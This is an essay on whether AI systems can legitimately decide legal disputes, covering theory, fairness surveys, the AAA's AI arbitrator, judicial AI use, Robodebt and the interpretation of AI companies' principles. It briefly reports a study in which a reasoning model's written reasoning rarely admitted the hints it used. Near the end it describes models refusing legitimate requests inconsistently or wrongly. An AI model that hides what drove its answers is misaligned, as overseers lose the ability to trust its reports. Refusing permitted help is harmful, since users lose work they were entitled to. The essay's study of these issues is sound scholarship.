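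A developer could supply the missing commitment by making the system store every reason it publishes and reject any later decision that conflicts with one, much as Horty's model prevents a court from reversing an existing ranking. Someone would still have to decide how broadly to read each stored reason, which is the same difficulty as with *Goodman*.

A stated reason may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time.

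The same complaint applies to judges. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment with a war crimes appeal, judges wrote about precedent and policy while their decisions followed the defendant's character. But an insincere reason still commits the court. Suppose a judge dislikes a defendant and rules against him by reading a precedent narrowly. If a defendant she likes later needs the broad reading, his opponent can quote her opinion against her. The commitment depends on what a court publishes and how later courts use it, so neither a judge's hidden motives nor a model's hidden workings would destroy it.

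Insincerity does more harm when the aim is to detect bias, and the model may have an advantage there. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors that algorithms can make the ingredients of a decision far more visible. A researcher can run a model on the same appeal a thousand times, changing only the defendant's name, which is impossible with a judge.

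Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, adds that a reason must come from a person who is responsible for it. He imagines a red-light camera system that automatically deducts fines from motorists' bank accounts, with no appeal. No official's prejudice affects the fine, but somebody still decided what the camera counts as running a light. Pasquale wants the law to attribute such judgments to particular people and make them explain themselves, though he is content for a chatbot to issue fishing licenses. Under his approach, a named official would have to be able to tell the restaurant's customer why spills in restaurants count the same as spills in shops, and would be held responsible if the explanation was bad.

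### Patterns in text

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that no current kind of AI could have a proper reason for a ruling, however good its answers. He imagines a Martian who can predict a judge's opinion word for word from the position of every particle, and a "syntax monster" that can do the same from the patterns of words in earlier documents. Each rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can only describe particles, and the monster can only describe how often certain words follow others.

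Neither answer offers any justification for the payment, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave with a chuckle. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets but not a judge, because a ruling needs a moral basis and a forecast doesn't. He concludes that any system that works by correlation fails in the same way, even if its text includes what looks like a justification.

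Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) defends the opposite principle, that people should evaluate the result and not the process. It proposes a test named after John Henry, who raced a steam drill in American folklore. A program and, say, ten average judges would each write opinions in ten cases, and a panel of experts would assess them without knowing which came from the program. If the program did at least as well as the average judge, it would be good enough for the job. The panel would judge the opinions by how persuasive they were, so an AI judge would draft the best argument for each possible result and adopt the most persuasive.

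Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that a justification written to support a ruling is not the basis on which anyone made it. He thinks this matters most in hard cases, where good arguments exist for more than one outcome. In his view, an outcome in such a case is right partly because it came from a process people could defend in advance, and deciding on the basis of reasons is such a process. He also argues that human review can't solve the problem, because a judge who reviewed the matter properly would be deciding it afresh, making the AI's decision redundant.

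His argument depends on a premise that is easier to establish for some models than for others. Nothing supports the notice-period formula's figure of 14.5 months except its fit with past awards. Language models are a harder case. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that human reasoning depends on neurons that have no knowledge of law, but says reasoning exists at a higher level than neurons, whereas statistical correlation is the highest level an algorithm has. That last claim is the point in dispute. If reasoning can arise from cells, he needs to show why it could not arise from calculations. Experiments could supply some evidence by testing whether a model's ruling changes when a relevant fact changes, such as how long the soup lay there, and stays the same when only the customer's accent changes. He could still object that such a model merely tracks which facts influence judges.

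One weakness of Volokh's test is that a sufficiently skillful program might pass it twice, by persuading one panel that the restaurant owes nothing and another that it must pay in full. *Generative Misinterpretation* charges that a model's interpretation can be a convincing facade, and this test might not expose one. The test would be harder to pass if the experts also read the best opinion for the other side and could question both.

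In *The Dead Law Theory* (2026), Catanzaro blames originalism, a theory of interpretation that predates the machines. Originalists hold that legal text keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted, and many try to recover that meaning from dictionaries and databases of old writing. Catanzaro argues that anyone who treats meaning as a fact about past usage has no grounds to reject an algorithm that measures usage. This is a fair challenge to such originalists, but the meaning of "reasonable care" has never been simply how people once used the phrase. An originalist could also reply that usage is only evidence of meaning.

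Catanzaro also predicts that AI-generated text will fill later models' training data, and that the resulting decay will eliminate marginal claims first. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues similarly reported in *Nature* in 2024 that the rarest patterns vanished first when they repeatedly trained models on other models' output. Historians can keep AI-generated text out of a database of eighteenth-century newspapers, but it is harder to keep it out of the web data used to train general-purpose models. Those models might lose unusual legal claims because such claims are rare in the data.

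Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn of ambiguity collapse, in which a model picks one of a term's several legitimate readings without showing that there was a choice. This danger would remain even if the model understood every word. Their legal example is *Snell*, a 2024 appeal about whether an insurance policy that covered landscaping applied to a man who had installed a ground-level trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether the installation was landscaping and got a confident yes, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that other prompts produce the opposite answer. Landscaping can mean making a garden attractive, maintaining its plants or reshaping the ground, and installing a trampoline fits some of these meanings better than others. The court did not need the answer, because the man had told the insurer that he did no work on recreational equipment.

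Judges also choose one reading and often write as if no other were possible. But the losing side's brief remains on file, a dissenting judge may publish the rival reading, and an appeal court can adopt it. Someone who asks a chatbot usually sees none of this. Agreement among models would not reassure Gur-Arieh and colleagues, since it could make a contested choice look like a fact. They suggest displaying several readings side by side. They also describe a content-moderation system that asks a model to judge each case under several paraphrases of the same policy and refers the case to people when the answers differ. The restaurant's customer could then learn that her claim depends on whether restaurants are like shops.

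### Correct, but not in charge

A litigant who accepts that a model's answer is right may still ask why she has to obey it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer authority from expertise: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A law professor who correctly explains how a court ought to rule, for example, cannot order the sheriff to collect damages.

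Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favorable to experts. He argued that a person normally has authority over someone who would do better at what she already has reason to do by following that person's directives than by judging for herself. Drivers, for example, have reason to get home and to avoid killing people. If they would do both better by obeying the speed a model sets for fog than by choosing their own, then on Raz's test they have a reason to treat that speed as binding.

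Raz's test doesn't apply to matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as choosing one's friends. He also held that a directive can bind only if it is, or is presented as, someone's view of how people ought to behave. A forecast of what courts would do is not obviously anyone's view of what the customer ought to accept, though a court or agency could adopt the forecast and present it as its own view. If the model gives the same answers as a good court, both pass the test equally well, so the test cannot settle which has the final word when somebody suspects an error.

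Scott Hershovitz objected in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (2003) that Raz considers the quality of directives but neglects how the people who issue them came to power. Citizens can accept a decision they think mistaken because they had an equal say in choosing the people who made it, or those who appointed them, but they did not elect the engineers who trained the model.

A legislature could remove much of this difficulty by appointing the model. Volokh accepts that AI judges would probably require amendments to the federal and state constitutions. If citizens made those amendments, the model's authority would have as good a democratic basis as that of many courts. But a company could later use a software update to replace the model, in effect, with a slightly different judge. The legislature would therefore have to appoint a particular version, decide who may change it,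 and keep the power to dismiss it.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson raise an objection that formally appointing a model to decide cases would not answer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy those who judge others should be liable to be judged themselves. A judge who holds that restaurants owe nothing to customers who slip on a fresh spill may slip on one next week, and a juror may one day stand trial. A model cannot fall, go to prison or lose a child in a custody dispute. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this would count against AI judges even if AI decisions were as good as people's.

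One objection is that role reversal is often a fiction. A judge with a secure salary is very unlikely to face eviction, and an elderly one will never again be the child in a custody case. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that the judge still belongs to the same body of citizens and has no permanent exemption from its laws. The legislators who adopted a model would also have to live under its rulings, which provides some indirect reciprocity. How much is lost by replacing a judge with a model probably depends on the case. Someone facing ten years in prison has good reason to want a judge who knows what ten years of a life is, but it is harder to see why a parking fine should require one.

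### Law or management

In *The Death of Law?* (2021), Timothy Endicott and Karen Yeung object that microdirectives would replace law with management. They define management as the particular control and direction of affairs, whereas law governs through general rules. They imagine a "legal satnav" on every phone that tells each person what to do next. They argue that a community governed this way would be orderly but not ruled by law.

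Endicott and Yeung base this on two principles. Under the principle of private agency, the state must treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves. Under the principle of public agency, the community must act through officials who can show the reasons for what they do. If a state governed by satnav, its only act would be to order everyone to follow whatever the machine produced. Endicott and Yeung concede that general rules are arbitrary at the edges, since a limit of 60 could just as well have been 58. They also apply both principles only "in certain crucial respects", and accept that computers could take over some parts of government.

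In *The Death of Law*, Lucy (2022) explains that modern law judges people by general standards. English negligence law, for example, holds every driver to the standard of a reasonably competent one. A driver cannot excuse a crash by showing that he had flu, slept badly and was in the middle of a divorce, or that he has never driven well. Feudal law, by contrast, gave earls and serfs different rights. Lucy expects the modern way of judging people to disappear before 2061, as designers find it cheaper to make misconduct impossible, for instance with cars that cannot exceed the speed limit.

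A learned standard need not be personal in the sense these writers object to. If a model calculates a reasonable speed from the fog, the traffic and the brakes, it applies the same standard to everyone on that road. The standard becomes personal when the developer adds the driver's age or accident record, as Casey and Niblett's dashboard would, and a legislature could forbid those inputs. The objection about public agency is harder to answer, because officials who adopt a model they cannot explain have no reasons to give, even if it treats everyone alike.

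Weber (2019), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, imagines software called Singulatim that predicts with certainty how the law applies to anyone in any situation. He distinguishes two forms of predictability that people want from law. The weak form lets people plan. The strong form, which he traces to John Locke, restrains government, because officials must rule by laws that people can understand, challenge and demand reasons for. Singulatim would provide only the weak form, since people could find out what the law required only by running the program.

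If a program could forecast a dictator's moods perfectly, his subjects could plan their lives around them, but he would still be ruling by whim. Weber accepts that Singulatim would make the legal system more efficient. His argument depends on stipulating that nobody can look inside Singulatim, so the argument would be much weaker against a system that published reasons and had to abide by them.

Markou argues that delay and dispute are part of what makes law legitimate. He calls this "structured friction", which includes the time procedure takes, the giving of reasons, and the chance to have an expectation disappointed and then revised. He thinks a system that answers every question immediately would shift discretion to the people who choose the training data, the thresholds and the facts to record, rather than eliminate it. In the spill example, someone has to decide whether the database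 has an entry for how long the floor was wet. Markou concludes that what the advocates of a legal singularity promise "is no longer law".

Markou reports how Aidid and Alarie answer critics of this kind. They argue that defending law's complexity treats lawyers and judges as an elite who decipher the law and everyone else as bit-players. Uncertainty, they say, puts legal advice out of reach of ordinary people and lets powerful people exploit the doubt. When scholars praise courts for experimenting, the litigants are the ones with "life, liberty or property" at stake. They add that computational law starts from the same established rules and facts as traditional law.

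Markou agrees that courts are slow, expensive and unequal, but replies that the contracts and data partnerships behind a legal prediction system are even less open to the public. That is plausible, though he does not measure it, and a court that a person cannot afford is not very open to her either. The better answer is to separate the kinds of friction. John Pokora gained nothing from delay itself, but he needed the power to contest the first answer. A system could give the restaurant's customer a free answer in seconds and still let her contest it in court. Aidid and Alarie's charge would then apply to the expense of courts but not to the right to use them. If no lawyer would take a case with a hopeless forecast, she could not use that right in practice, and Markou's complaint would stand.

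### What people think is fair

Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide. This belief matters in practice because people are more likely to obey law they regard as fair, but it does not establish that the decision-maker has that right. A court that acquits a widely hated defendant may seem unfair to most people and still have the right to acquit him.

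Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,710 American adults in September 2020. Each read about a man seeking a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how the decision was made. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

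Ratings were 0.47 points lower on average when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised them by 0.30 points and a traceable decision by 0.31. The spread of the answers implies that the penalty for using an algorithm was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a modest effect. It did not differ detectably between the camera and the manslaughter sentence, although the researchers had thought people might mind a machine less in a dispute over a refund. If the effects simply add up, the ratings compare like this:

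| Decision-maker | No hearing, decision not traceable | Hearing and traceable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 |
| Algorithm | −0.47 | +0.14 |

An algorithm with both safeguards therefore ranks slightly above a human with neither, but well below a human with both. This supports the case for machines mainly where courts now decide on paper, without a hearing or a clear explanation.

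In an exploratory analysis by Chen and colleagues, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap between ratings of the human and the algorithm than beliefs about whether John had a voice or the decision-maker understood him. Fuller and Waldron might have expected the algorithm's inability to listen to matter more. The stories described the human and the algorithm as equally expert, but participants apparently did not simply accept that the algorithm was accurate, so published accuracy figures might narrow the gap. However, participants spent only a few minutes reading about a stranger's case, and someone who has just lost her own case may care more about who listened to her.

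Later experiments added a human judge who consults an algorithm. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), participants rated AI judges as significantly less fair than human judges, both in procedure and in how they treated the parties, but rated human judges who consulted an algorithm much like those who did not. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants. When a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, the fairness gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

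The gap also disappeared when the person barely reviewed the recommendation. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm acceptable to the public. A judge who glances at a recommended sentence and signs it has not weighed the arguments or formed her own reasons. The defendant is no better off than if the algorithm alone had sentenced him, but people will think he had a fair hearing.

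## Systems in use and ways to share the work with human judges

The most detailed attempt to build real human review of a machine's work into a procedure comes from private arbitration.

### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that has administered private disputes since 1926, launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone and both agree to use it, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards and on examples labeled by experts, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Two arbitration lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) put the figure at about 1,400 cases, all without witness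 testimony. They consider this collection unusual and expect the lack of similar ones to make it harder to extend the tool to other disputes.

Suppose a roofer claims $40,000 from a contractor, who replies that the roof leaks. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the roofer files online and pays $2,500, and the contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. If the contractor refuses and their contract calls for AAA arbitration, the case goes to the association's ordinary procedure. If he agrees, the roofer has ten business days to submit evidence and arguments, the contractor has ten to answer, and the roofer has ten to reply. The AI summarizes each side's submissions, and both sides can comment on the summaries. It also picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster.

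The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and must normally issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. If both sides use all their time, the case takes nine weeks plus the comment period. After issuing the award, the arbitrator can correct a slip such as a wrong sum, but cannot reconsider the decision.

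Both parties consent to the AI making what the rules call a "preliminary decision", but the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page says that only the human arbitrator decides the case. The two descriptions are compatible if the arbitrator really reconsiders the draft, but the parties can't check whether that happened. They see the AI's summaries but not its analysis of the issues or its draft award. The roofer could point out that the AI had misdated an invoice, but he would have no chance to answer a bad inference from the correct date.

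The association could make the human review easier to assess by publishing how often arbitrators change a draft's outcome. A low rate could mean that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators are careless. To help tell which, the association could plant serious errors in practice drafts and count how many the arbitrators catch.

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. A party who benefits from delay has little reason to agree to a faster procedure. The association advertises time savings of 20 to 25 percent and cost savings of at least 35 percent. These figures did not come from live cases, since the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025) gave them just before the launch and attributed them to "early testing".

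The association promised to add other kinds of dispute during 2026. The first addition was a separate product, the Resolution Simulator, which forecasts an arbitrator's decision from one party's submission. In the spring, the law firm Dechert expected the simulator to launch in June and to cover commercial as well as construction disputes. The association now offers the simulator on its page, but still describes the AI arbitrator there as a tool for two-party, documents-only construction cases.

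The simulator uses the same AI reasoning as the arbitrator, so if human arbitrators leave most drafts unchanged, the simulator's forecasts will be accurate whether or not the awards are right.

The awards also don't develop the law, because they are confidential and set no precedent. If the roofer's case raised a new question about who pays for a leak, the next roofer would not learn the answer. A later version of the AI might learn it if the association added the award to its training data, but that version would then be learning partly from the AI's own drafts.

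### Judges who use AI

Judge Newsom, who asked ChatGPT about landscaping in his *Snell* concurrence (2024), suggested that judges might consult language models about the ordinary meaning of words, alongside dictionaries and other sources. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three models about the phrase "physically restrained" ten times each to see how much their answers varied. A judge who uses models this way can still ignore their answers. But Ho and Martin (2026) warn in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that judges who treat a model as a neutral measure of meaning may quietly give its developer influence over the law.

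Most judicial use of AI is less visible than Newsom's. Ho and Martin cite a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22 percent did so weekly or daily. About 20 percent banned AI in their chambers, 18 percent discouraged it, and nearly a quarter had no official policy. Even if the sample was random, the share of all federal judges who had used AI could be about nine points higher or lower. Interim guidance from July 2025 warns federal judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI, but the judiciary has not published it.

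*Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reports that two of California's most important courts are testing a tool that can draft orders and write research memos. Los Angeles County's court began its pilot in February. Judges have used the tool mainly in civil cases, but documents the reporters obtained raise the possibility of using it in criminal cases. According to the headline, people won't know whether the tool is reviewing their case.

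A judge who carefully checks an AI memo can still miss what the memo leaves out. Ho and Martin asked an AI agent to analyze the objections in 88,800 public comments on a federal agency's repeal of its environmental regulations. In 18 minutes the agent produced a memo with citations that a reader could verify. But it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search, so the memo could omit an objection that only one organization had raised, even if every citation was correct. In another test, a model wrote questions for judges to ask at a hearing and gave each issue about as much attention as the lawyers' briefs had, whereas judges often use hearings to ask about what the lawyers avoided.

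Ho and Martin want the judiciary to run a secure test environment where judges can compare models and study such failures before relying on the models in real cases. This would also teach judges to look at both how an agent searched and what it wrote.

Two rulings in 2026 considered what happens when a decision-maker relies too heavily on AI. The first concerned a Quebec arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, who had dismissed a claim for CAD 1,225,000 because the claimants had missed a deadline. None of the legal authorities in his award existed. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) explains that the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award because it found, on the balance of probabilities, that Jeanniot had delegated his decision to AI. An error of law alone would not have been grounds for annulment.

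Jeanniot told a trade journal that he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities. The court accepted that an arbitrator may use AI much as a judge uses a law clerk, and that minor errors do not necessarily invalidate an award. But the invented authorities were the only ones supporting the award's reasoning. The case suggests that a decision-maker who chooses the outcome but leaves the legal reasons to a machine has delegated too much.

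Arbitration Matters' *Québec* notes that the legal question was whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties chose. A party to an AAA case would find it harder to complain about an AI draft, because both sides agreed to have one. Law360 expects challenges to awards drafted this way to focus on disclosure, fair process and whether the human arbitrator exercised independent judgment.

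In the second case, *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant sued a state judge, claiming that she had relied entirely on AI to decide his case. He argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act, so the immunity that protects judges from lawsuits did not apply. In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada dismissed the suit because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function. Eugene Volokh pointed out in Reason that the judge would be immune even if the accusation were true, but a litigant can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint. The decision does not give judges permission to delegate their rulings to AI. However, a litigant can use those remedies only if he finds out that the judge used AI, which is why California's lack of disclosure matters.

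### Robodebt and SCHUFA

Appeals protect people poorly when an automated answer takes effect unless they disprove it. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim money from welfare recipients. Robodebt applied a fixed formula rather than a learned standard. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

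A woman might have earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for her 13 fortnights on benefits. The formula averaged her income to $1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she appeared to have hidden $13,000. If she did not reply to the government's letter, or could not find her old payslips, the government based her debt on that average.

An average does not show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. Terry Carney, a member of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal, held in 2017 that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish such first-level decisions, so other recipients could not rely on them. The scheme continued until late 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from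 some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal".

A good learned standard would probably have made fewer mistakes than Robodebt's formula. It could still have done similar damage if people had to disprove its answers and their successful appeals helped nobody else. Markou expects automation to relocate discretion. That discretion includes deciding how to handle exceptions, and Robodebt's designers exercised it when they decided what would happen to someone who did not reply.

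The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. After a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, the applicant might have had no remedy, because the bank could have said that an employee, not a machine, made the decision.

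The same reasoning could apply to an AI draft that a human usually signs unchanged. The test is how heavily the human relies on the draft, so adding a signature would not be enough. The regulation still allows automated decisions when the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them, or legislation authorizes them. In the first two cases, the person keeps the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the result.

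National laws differ on which decisions they let machines make. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the matter leaves no room for discretion or judgment. This roughly allows machines to apply rules and reserves standards for people. Section 35a would not have excluded Robodebt's formula as too open-ended, but the scheme would have lacked the required legislative permission, because no Australian statute authorized debts calculated from averages. Mayer Brown notes that Article 1450 of France's Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator.

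### Advice, appeals and referrals

If the model only advises, a judge still hears every case, so the court continues to produce precedents but saves little time. The court could limit overreliance by having judges record a tentative view before they see the model's output. The records would show how often the model changed a judge's mind, and reviewers could assess whether the changes were improvements.

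Letting the model decide, with an appeal to a judge, saves much more. But if the model wrongly rejects 60 claims and only a quarter of those claimants appeal, 45 wrong results will stand even if the judge corrects all the others. People are more likely to appeal if appealing is free and the model's answer has no effect until they have had time to object. The judge should consider the case from the beginning, and publish any ruling on an open question, which Carney's tribunal did not do.

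A third design doesn't depend on the claimant noticing a mistake. The model decides the cases it is sure about and sends the rest to court. How sure it should have to be depends on the costs. Suppose that a hearing costs 1,000, a wrong result costs 5,000, and the court is always right. If the model has a probability *p* of being wrong, the case should go to court when the expected cost of error exceeds the cost of a hearing:

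> 5,000*p* > 1,000, so *p* > 20 percent

A published ruling also helps people outside the case. If it is worth 500 to them, the threshold falls:

> 5,000*p* + 500 > 1,000, so *p* > 10 percent

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, the model has a 3 percent chance of error in each of 700, 15 percent in each of 200 and 35 percent in each of the remaining 100. The last column of the table subtracts 500 for each published ruling.

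| Cases sent to court | Hearings | Expected errors | Cost of hearings and errors | Cost minus value of rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86 | 430,000 | 430,000 |
| Chance of error above 20% | 100 | 51 | 355,000 | 305,000 |
| Chance of error above 10% | 300 | 21 | 405,000 | 255,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

The 20 percent threshold is cheapest for the parties, but the 10 percent one is cheapest for society. The difference comes from the 200 disputes with a 15 percent chance of error. A hearing in one of these costs the parties 1,000 and saves them an expected 750, so they would rather accept the model's answer. The state would have to pay at least 250 toward each hearing to cover the parties' expected loss, and the public would get a ruling worth 500.

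Real courts make mistakes too. If the court were wrong 5 percent of the time, the thresholds would rise to 25 and 15 percent. The value of a ruling to other people also varies. The first decision on whether the new spill rule covers restaurants might be worth several thousand, and the fiftieth almost nothing. If a ruling is worth more to others than the hearing costs, the case should go to court even if the model is certain to be right. Referral should therefore depend on whether the question is new as well as on the model's uncertainty.

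The main weakness of this design is that it relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. The model might give a very confident answer about the trucks with linked brakes, for instance, and the case that most needs a court would then not reach one. Letting either party demand a hearing would help. The court could also hear a random sample of the confident cases. Hearing 14 of the 700 would cost 14,000. If the model were wrong in 30 percent of the 700, the chance that the sample contained no errors would be less than 1 percent. A sample that small would often miss a rise in the error rate from 3 percent to 6 percent, but the results would accumulate from year to year.

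Someone also has to set the cost of an error at 5,000. The same sum matters more to a tenant than to an insurer, and wrongly losing custody of a child has no sensible price. For such cases, a legislature could require a hearing regardless of the model's confidence.

### Choosing a model by contract

Businesses could also choose a model in their contracts. Arbel and Hoffman propose "Choice of Model" clauses, which would work somewhat like clauses that choose which state's law governs a contract. Under their proposal, courts would treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence, which the other side could contest.

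A useful clause would have to name the exact version of the model and specify which documents it reads, who writes the question and how many times they ask it. A ten-year supply contract will outlast most commercial models, so the parties would also need either a model they can store or a way to choose a replacement. Such clauses might also change how people write contracts. Because models tend to supply the usual term, a company that wanted an unusual one would have more reason to spell it out.

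Consent means less when one side writes the contract. A large company could test several models on its standard terms, then name the one that most often favored it in the contract its customers click to accept. The lawyers in Law360 expect some contracts to limit AI arbitration to smaller claims and let parties opt in or out when a dispute arises, which would give customers a second chance to refuse. Quinn Emanuel says parties may instead start requiring a human arbitrator.

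A clause also binds only the people who agreed to it. The roofer and the contractor can choose a model to interpret their payment terms, but they can't use it to decide how much care they owe a passerby who might be hit by a falling tile.

### Who interprets an AI company's principles

AI companies also face the problem of open-ended standards, because they write principles for their models in ordinary language. Caputo argues that the models are acting like judges, since they have to interpret those principles in situations nobody described in advance. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model criticizes and revises its own answers in light of written principles, and the company trains it on the results, so the model is often the first to interpret a principle.

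Suppose a user wants help finding a former business partner's home address so he can serve court papers on him. One principle favors helping, and another protects the partner's privacy. A model might help one user with this request and refuse the next. The second user can rephrase his request or try another company's model, but he has no one independent to appeal to.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to prefer the reading that makes the document most coherent, given the text, the company's explanations and the company's views on particular cases. This resembles Dworkin's approach to law, except that Claude, unlike Dworkin's judge, works for the body that wrote the text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by who gave them and illustrates its principles with examples of better and worse answers. At both companies, the people who wrote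 the principles also settle their meaning, by changing the text or the training.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Luxi He and colleagues, borrowed two remedies from law. One was to rewrite ambiguous principles, as an agency might clarify its regulations. The other was to tell models how to interpret them, much as canons of interpretation guide judges. In tests on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, both made judgments more consistent across a panel of interpreters. But models can agree on a wrong reading. If told to interpret every exception to privacy narrowly, they might all refuse to give the address, even if refusing was a mistake.

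Recorded cases could supply what general principles leave out. Caputo discusses researchers who align models with collections of decided cases, and draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy. Sunstein observed that people can often agree on the result of a case without agreeing on a theory behind it. A panel might agree that the user should get the address, although some members care most about access to the courts and others about the user's freedom. In Horty's terms, it would have ranked one reason above another:

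> needs the address for a pending lawsuit > the address is private

If a later user also had a lawsuit but was under a court order to stay away from his former partner, the panel could distinguish the first case. Outsiders could check whether new versions of the model followed the ranking. However, people with bad intentions could learn from published cases which story to tell.

The record would work as precedent only if the company had to follow it. Otherwise, a company that writes the principles, trains the model and decides the disputes can drop an inconvenient case when it releases the next version. Meta, the owner of Facebook, partly limited its own power in this way when it set up its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post. The board's rulings on particular posts bind Meta, and its charter gives earlier decisions precedential value, but its policy recommendations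 are advisory.

A similar board for AI models could hear only a tiny share of disputes, so its rulings would matter mainly through their effect on other conversations. The company would have to train the model on the rulings or have the model look them up. The board would also have trouble finding cases where the model treated users inconsistently, because a user whose request is refused rarely knows that the model helped someone else with the same request. Since the board's authority would come from the company, it could settle what the principles mean but could not help a user who thought the principles themselves were wrong.
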